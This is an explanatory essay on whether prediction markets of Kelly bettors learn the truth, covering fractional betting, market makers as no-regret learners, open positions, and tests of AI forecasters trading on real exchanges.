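Bottazzi and Giachini repeated the two-trader experiment at λ = 0.01, with a million runs for each value of π, and found that for many values the average price differed from the truth. Kets and colleagues had believed that the price was right on average, even though it never settled.

The formula for price changes shows why. Upward and downward moves must balance in the long run, so π equals the average price weighted by the step size k. With two traders, k shrinks as the price nears either trader's belief, so the price spends more time there, which shifts the plain average away from π. But at λ = 0.01 the shift is tiny. For Kets and colleagues' example, expanding the formula for small λ gives a bias of about 0.0003, while the price has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Their margin of error was the range containing the middle 90% of their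 runs, which was much too wide to reveal such a small bias.

The bias is more serious at the fractions gamblers use, such as a half or a quarter. It can also put the average price further from the true probability than one of the traders' beliefs. With a true probability of 0.2, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.32, and λ = 0.96, Bottazzi and Giachini found an average price of 0.3191, so the trader who believed 0.1 was closer to the truth.

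The abstract of the published version, *Far from the madding crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019), sounds more favorable. It repeats that prices generally differ from the true probability, but adds that when several traders survive, the average price has "lower information loss than any individual belief". The two statements are compatible because they use different measures of error. Information loss is the expected log loss of a forecast beyond that of the true probability. In the example above, it is 0.0444 for the belief of 0.1, 0.0360 for the belief of 0.32, and 0.0355 for the average price. The average price has the lowest loss by a very small margin, even though it is further from the true probability of 0.2 than the belief of 0.1 is.

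The working paper already contained a proof of this for two traders. The proof also shows that the price's information loss, averaged over rounds, is no greater than either trader's, which matters more to someone who sees only today's price. The 1/λ bound leads to the same conclusion, because its regret term shrinks to zero when divided by the number of rounds. Sant'Anna Magazine's *Far from the Madding Crowd* (2019), a summary from the researchers' university, adds that in the worst case, when one trader takes all the money, the price only matches the best individual forecast.

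Bottazzi and Giachini also confirmed the conjecture about very small bets, using an approximation that treats the price as moving continuously. As λ approaches zero, the average price approaches the truth and the fluctuations shrink to zero. They doubted that this limit had much practical importance. If people bet little because they dislike risk, λ = 0.01 implies a relative risk aversion between 75 and 120, compared with 1 for log utility. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, at most 6% of participants had a value above 1.37. The objection is weaker if people bet little because they trust the market, although at λ = 0.01 they would have to treat the market as having 99 times as much evidence as they do, and few would.

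Convergence can also be slow. With beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, λ = 0.01 and a true probability of 0.6, the price takes about 280 rounds to close half of a small gap. Wealth can take far longer, as *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) shows for a market with a third trader who believes 0.5. Kets and colleagues had concluded that all three traders survive at λ = 0.01, and the 2016 working paper also predicted that everyone would survive at small enough fractions. By 2019 Bottazzi and Giachini had proved that at most two traders can survive.

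| Belief | Average wealth share after 90,000 rounds | Long-run average share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.668 |
| 0.8 | 0.392 | 0.332 |

The long-run figures required a warm-up of more than four million rounds. Both sets of shares give an average price within 0.001 of the true 0.6, so the price was nearly right long before the losing trader had disappeared.

### When trust in the market pays

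In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Dindo and Massari (2020) studied a broader model in which traders also save and consume. Each trader blends a fixed private belief with the market's belief. With log utility and constant total wealth, these traders are fractional Kelly bettors. Dindo and Massari measured accuracy by average expected log loss and asked when the price is more accurate than the best private belief.

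Two conditions are sufficient for the price to be more accurate in the long run than every trader's private belief. First, the most accurate trader must give the price some weight. Second, when that trader owns nearly everything, another trader's blended belief must be more accurate than the price. In Dindo and Massari's example, the true probability is 0.5, the traders believe 0.4 and 0.7, and each gives their own belief a weight of λ = 0.2. When the first trader owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.4 and the second trader's blended belief is about 0.46, which is closer to the truth, so both conditions hold. For these beliefs, the second condition holds whenever λ_2, the second trader's weight on their own belief, is below two thirds.

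The first condition matters because if the best trader bets full Kelly, the price is only as accurate as that trader's belief, though the other trader may still survive. A full Kelly bettor's wealth share depends on the gap between the market's total log loss and their own, so if the price kept beating the bettor by some amount per round, their share would fall to zero. If traders are more risk-averse than log utility implies, the price can beat the best trader even if that trader ignores the market.

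Dindo and Massari also proved that if some traders have beliefs on both sides of the truth and give the price nearly all the weight, the price becomes nearly correct. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy because the traders' trust in the market makes its price reliable.

All three groups agree that when full Kelly bettors have fixed beliefs, the most accurate bettor ends up with almost all the wealth, and that no choice of λ helps when everyone errs in the same direction. They also agree that when beliefs lie on both sides of the truth, small enough bets let bettors who disagree keep their wealth and bring the price close to the truth. The remaining dispute is mostly about bets of realistic size, where the answer depends on how error is measured. Log loss is the better measure for this market because it determines who gains wealth, but someone who needs the probability itself may care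 that 0.3191 is a poor estimate of 0.2.

### Traders who change their minds

These results assume that private beliefs never change. Bottazzi and Giachini defended this as realistic, because traders who could learn the truth would end up agreeing, and real traders don't. They also examined a trader who replaces their belief each round with the last market price. The price then moves steadily towards the other trader's belief and stays there, even if the imitator initially knew the truth. Following the market price therefore helps only if traders keep betting partly on their own views.

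Learning from outcomes works better. Easley and colleagues compared full Kelly bettors who learn in different ways, measuring each one's regret against the best fixed forecast in hindsight. They proved that a trader survives only if this regret stays within a constant of every rival's. A Bayesian who considers a finite list of probabilities that includes the true one has bounded expected regret, and so drives out a learner whose regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, a rate usually considered excellent. If the list misses the true probability, even by a little, the Bayesian loses everything to the other learner. In both cases the price approaches the truth, because its log loss stays within a constant of the winner's.

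## Markets as learning algorithms: market makers, open positions and real exchanges

Beygelzimer and colleagues ended the 2012 paper with two questions. Their result uses a logarithm in both the traders' utility and the measure of error, and they asked about changing each one. The first question is whether someone can design a market whose price still has low log-loss regret when traders don't bet by the Kelly rule. The second is whether someone can design a market in which Kelly bettors do well by another measure of error, such as squared error.

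Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock could say only a little about traders who don't bet Kelly. If traders have constant risk aversion, the market price is Pennock and Wellman's weighted geometric mean of their beliefs, and past wins and losses don't affect the weights. In a mixed market, a Kelly bettor comes to dominate any other trader whose log loss is the same or worse. Because a better forecaster who sizes bets badly may still lose out, they suggested that prediction markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option. For instance, a trader could enter a probability and let the exchange work out the stake. The regret bound would then cover everyone who chose the option.

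### The market maker as learner

Two years earlier, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, had connected markets and learning in another way. They studied markets run by a market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of each trade. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known one, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Suppose traders have bought q more contracts on an event than against it. Hanson's price is then

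p_m = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b)),

where the operator chooses b. A larger b means that each purchase moves the price less. Unlike the auctioneer in the 2012 model, this market maker can lose money, but never more than b ln N on an event with N possible outcomes. With b = 100 and a yes/no event, the most it can lose is $69.

Chen and Vaughan showed how to turn any market maker with limited losses into an algorithm for learning from experts. The algorithm simulates a market with one contract per expert. In each round, every expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm then simulates a trader who sells ε contracts on each expert for every unit of that expert's loss. Selling lowers the price, and the prices serve as the experts' weights in the next round.

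The algorithm's regret is low because the market maker's losses are limited. Over all rounds, the market maker pays the simulated sellers about ε times the algorithm's total loss, because the prices it pays are the algorithm's weights. If the best expert's contract is the one that pays out, the sellers owe ε times that expert's total loss. The difference is ε times the regret, and it can't be much more than the market maker's maximum loss. With Hanson's rule, the algorithm is a standard one called Weighted Majority, and with the best choice of ε, its regret after T rounds with N experts is at most 2√(T ln N). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 429, or 0.043 a round. Unlike the 2012 bound, this bound grows with T, because the algorithm's loss is the average of the experts' losses.

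Chen and Vaughan also proved that market makers with convex cost functions, a broad class that includes Hanson's, correspond exactly to the Follow the Regularized Leader algorithms. These algorithms choose the weights that minimize the sum of past loss and a penalty, which keeps the weights from changing too abruptly and is determined by the market maker's pricing rule.

In this work the market maker is the learner, the trades are its data, and nobody's wealth or track record matters. In the 2012 paper the auctioneer only matches orders. The wealth distribution is the learner, the traders are the experts, and settled events are the data.

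Hanson's market maker pays a trader b ln(p′/p) for moving the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′. A trader who has enough money and cares only about expected profit therefore moves the price to their own belief. The price then matches the belief of whoever traded last, however bad that person's record, so the market maker alone doesn't resolve the first of the 2012 questions.

### Kelly bettors and a market maker

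Later in 2012, Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid combined Kelly bettors with a market maker in *Interpreting prediction markets*. In their model, traders arrive one at a time, each with a belief and an amount of money drawn at random. Each trader orders the number of contracts that the Kelly rule gives at the posted price, and the market maker then adjusts the price. Under Hanson's rule, an order for r contracts adds r/b to the log odds, ln(p_m/(1 − p_m)).

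Suppose the price is 0.50 and a trader with $1 believes the probability is 0.70. The Kelly order is 0.8 contracts. With b = 10 the order raises the price to 0.52, and with b = 1 it raises the price to 0.69, almost the trader's belief.

Frongillo and colleagues proved that the price follows stochastic mirror descent. Gradient descent searches for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The stochastic version estimates the slope from one random sample at a time, so its steps are noisy. Mirror descent takes the steps on a transformed scale, here the log odds, which keeps the price between 0 and 1. The function in this case is proportional to the extra log loss a forecaster would expect from using the price if the traders' mean belief were the true probability. It is lowest when the price equals the mean belief. Each arriving trader supplies one noisy estimate of the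 slope, and 1/b sets the step size.

Because the steps don't shrink, the price never settles and keeps moving towards the latest trader's belief. The average of all prices so far provably stays close to the mean belief. The theory suggests that a market maker who wants the price itself to settle should increase b in proportion to the square root of the number of trades.

To test this, the researchers used a survey in which people had estimated the probability that a candidate would win each of the 50 US states. They treated each state's answers as the beliefs of a population of traders with $1 each, and simulated 100 trades at nine values of b, with 20 runs for each value. In one state, where opinions varied widely around a mean of 0.26, the average price estimated the mean belief much better than the latest price did when b was 1. The latest price did better only in the early trades at larger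 values of b. In another state, where nearly everyone was confident and the mean was 0.90, the average lost most of its advantage. The latest price was the better estimate across the states where people largely agreed. One likely reason is that every simulation started at 0.50, so the average included the early prices on the way up.

None of these events settles during trading, so the price comes to reflect the traders' average belief, not which of them is right. Frongillo and colleagues also describe the 2012 paper, inaccurately, as analysing an equivalence to stochastic gradient descent. The paper never mentions gradient descent. One can rewrite Bayes' rule as mirror descent on wealth shares, but Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock did not.

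### Many outcomes and partial news

The 2012 proof covers events with two outcomes. Daniel Filan extended it to any number of outcomes in *Kelly bettors*, a 2018 post on the Alignment Forum. A Kelly bettor still divides their money among the contracts in proportion to their own probabilities, and the price formula and the wealth update keep the same form for each outcome. Filan also treated continuous outcomes, such as where a dart lands on a board, though he calls the most general version of the proof sketchy.

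The post adds that the equivalence holds even when traders never learn the exact outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben have 50 cents each and bet on a race with three runners. Ann gives the runners probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the prices are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. Ann ends up with 0.625 contracts on the first runner, 0.75 on the second and 0.25 on the third. Then they learn only that the third runner didn't win. If the other two prices keep their old ratio, a contract on the first runner is now worth two thirds of a dollar and one on the second is worth a third, so Ann's contracts are worth 66.7 cents. She would have had the same amount if they had bet directly on whether the third runner would lose, with Ann giving that a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.4.

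### Bets that are still open

In practice people trade on an election for months before anyone knows the result. Beuoy worked out what happens when Kelly bettors change their minds with bets still open. Suppose trader i has cash b_i and holds h_i contracts, where a negative number means a bet against the event. At price p_m this position is worth b_i + h_i p_m. The trader rebalances as if starting afresh with that much money, so if the event happens they will have (p_i/p_m)(b_i + h_i p_m). These amounts must add up to all the money in the market, which is 1, and solving for the price gives

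p_m = Σ p_i b_i / (1 − Σ p_i h_i).

In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice have $50 each and forecast a basketball game at the start of every quarter. Bob puts the home team's chance of winning at 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%. Alice puts it at 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%.

At the start the price is 65 cents, and Bob spends $21.43 on about 33 contracts. A quarter later he and Alice agree on a probability of 50%, so he sells his contracts at 50 cents and has $45.05 left. Alice then raises her estimate to 80%, the price becomes 66 cents, and Bob bets against the home team. When he comes to agree with her on 80% in the last quarter, he has to close that bet at a loss too. He finishes with $40.55 and Alice with $59.45. The home team wins, but by then neither has any money at stake.

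Bob and Alice made the same four forecasts in a different order, so they have the same average log loss and Brier score (the squared error of a forecast). Their betting results differ because Bob twice had to adopt Alice's opinion. When forecasts change before an event settles, final wealth depends on their timing as well as their accuracy.

Beuoy proposes using such contests to decide which of two forecasting models is correct. He simulated 10,000 games of a sport resembling volleyball, played to 100 points, and counted how often each method ranked the correct model higher after a single game.

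| Fault in the incorrect model | Kelly wealth | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a point set at 0.53 instead of 0.50 | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Chance of winning a point set at 0.50 instead of 0.53 | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The betting contest was best at detecting models that changed their forecasts for no good reason, but it did worse in the second case. Beuoy then let wealth carry over from game to game for 110 pairs of models. After five games, betting picked the correct model more often than the scores did for 98 pairs and less often for 11. After 50 games, it was ahead for 61 pairs, behind for 2 and level for the rest.

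This is good evidence for using bets to judge forecasts that change over time. It doesn't contradict the 2012 result that log loss alone determines wealth, because in that setting each trader makes one forecast per event. Beuoy's average log loss counts a forecast after every point, so a single game contributes more than a hundred forecasts of the same outcome.

### When an accurate forecaster loses money

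The largest exchanges today, Kalshi and Polymarket, match traders' offers to buy and sell without a central market maker. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) found in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that a forecaster who is more accurate than the price cannot always count on making money there with Kelly bets.

Their example has three outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
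|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The forecaster's squared distance from the truth is 0.918 and the market's is 0.980, so the forecaster has the better Brier score. But a Kelly bettor with the forecaster's beliefs loses 28% of their money on average.

Under log loss the comparison reverses. The forecaster's expected loss is 2.73 and the market's is 2.09, mainly because the forecaster gives only 4% to the most likely outcome. A Kelly bettor's wealth should therefore shrink, as the 2012 result predicts. The example would be impossible if accuracy were measured by log loss, because when a Kelly bettor's expected log loss is lower than the market's, the expected logarithm of their wealth rises, and so does their expected wealth.

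On a yes/no contract, a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the price always bets on the right side, so their expected profit is positive. But their wealth can still shrink towards zero. Suppose the true probability is 0.20, the price stays at 0.32 and a Kelly bettor believes 0.10. The bettor's expected profit is 12% of their wealth each round, but over many rounds their wealth shrinks by about 0.8% a round, because rare large losses outweigh the frequent gains when returns compound.

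This bears on the second question from 2012. A market of Kelly bettors can take money from the forecaster with the smaller squared error, so it offers no general protection under that measure. Gu and colleagues devised a different betting strategy for each scoring rule. Each strategy's expected profit is the forecaster's advantage under that rule, plus a bonus for disagreeing with the price, minus the cost of moving the price. For the Brier score, the forecaster orders contracts in proportion to p − p_m, which makes money in the three-outcome example.

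Ann and Ben used the same linear rule in the earlier variant of their market, where each ordered w_i(p_i − p_m) contracts. If everyone bets this way, the market has a regret bound for squared error. With y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, trader i's wealth changes by the factor

1 + (p_i − p_m)(y − p_m).

Because e^(−x²/2) is concave between −1 and 1, this factor is at least e^(½(y − p_m)² − ½(y − p_i)²). No trader's share of the wealth can exceed 1, so multiplying over all rounds shows that the market's total squared error exceeds trader i's by at most 2 ln(1/w_i). For 100 equally rich traders, this bound is 9.2, however many rounds they play. This doesn't answer the 2012 question, which was about traders with log utility, but it shows that a different rule for sizing bets can give a guarantee for a different measure of accuracy.

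### Real money and AI forecasters

Gu and colleagues tested betting strategies on 94,453 forecasts by AI models about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Five of the 18 forecasters, two of which were the same model with different prompts, clearly beat the market's Brier score. In simulated trading, the Brier strategy earned each of the five between 26% and 39%. The strategy the researchers call the Kelly criterion wiped out four of them and earned the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 1,200%.

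These Kelly results are weak evidence about the rule in the 2012 paper, because the formula in the researchers' appendix is correct for buying but not for betting against an event. It stakes |p − p_m|/(1 − p_m) of the trader's wealth on either side, and allows borrowing when this is more than 1. At a price of 0.90 and a belief of 0.50, it stakes four times the trader's wealth, while the Kelly rule stakes 44%. A real Kelly bettor never borrows. If they bet on one event at a time and paid no fees, their final wealth would follow directly from their log loss and the market's.

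Trading costs are a more serious problem for the theory. In a live test on Kalshi, the researchers gave $200 to an agent that ran on Gemini 3 and used the Brier strategy. After 26 days it had $360.67, although its return falls from 80% to 24% without its three best and three worst trades. It had also paid $26.31 in fees, 13% of its starting money, whereas the regret bound assumes that no money leaves the market. Exchanges also have a gap between the best offers to buy and to sell. A trader whose belief falls inside the gap shouldn't bet, so small differences in accuracy don't shift wealth between traders.

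Gu and colleagues cite studies by Joshua Della Vedova and by Jang and colleagues in which forecasters who were more accurate than the market on average routinely failed to profit. They also cite Prophet Arena, a leaderboard that converts AI forecasts into trades, where every agent lost money even though several were more accurate than the market. If this is typical of the people and programs on an exchange, wealth won't reliably reach the best forecasters, and settled bets will improve prices more slowly than the model predicts, or not at all.

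AI models have also been poor at sizing their bets. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models, since superseded, bet on a season of English Premier League football at bookmakers' odds. All five lost money on average, and their forecasts had a higher log loss than the odds, so correct Kelly stakes would probably have lost money too. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly betting but never used it. One of these models, Kimi K2.5, later staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match by accident.
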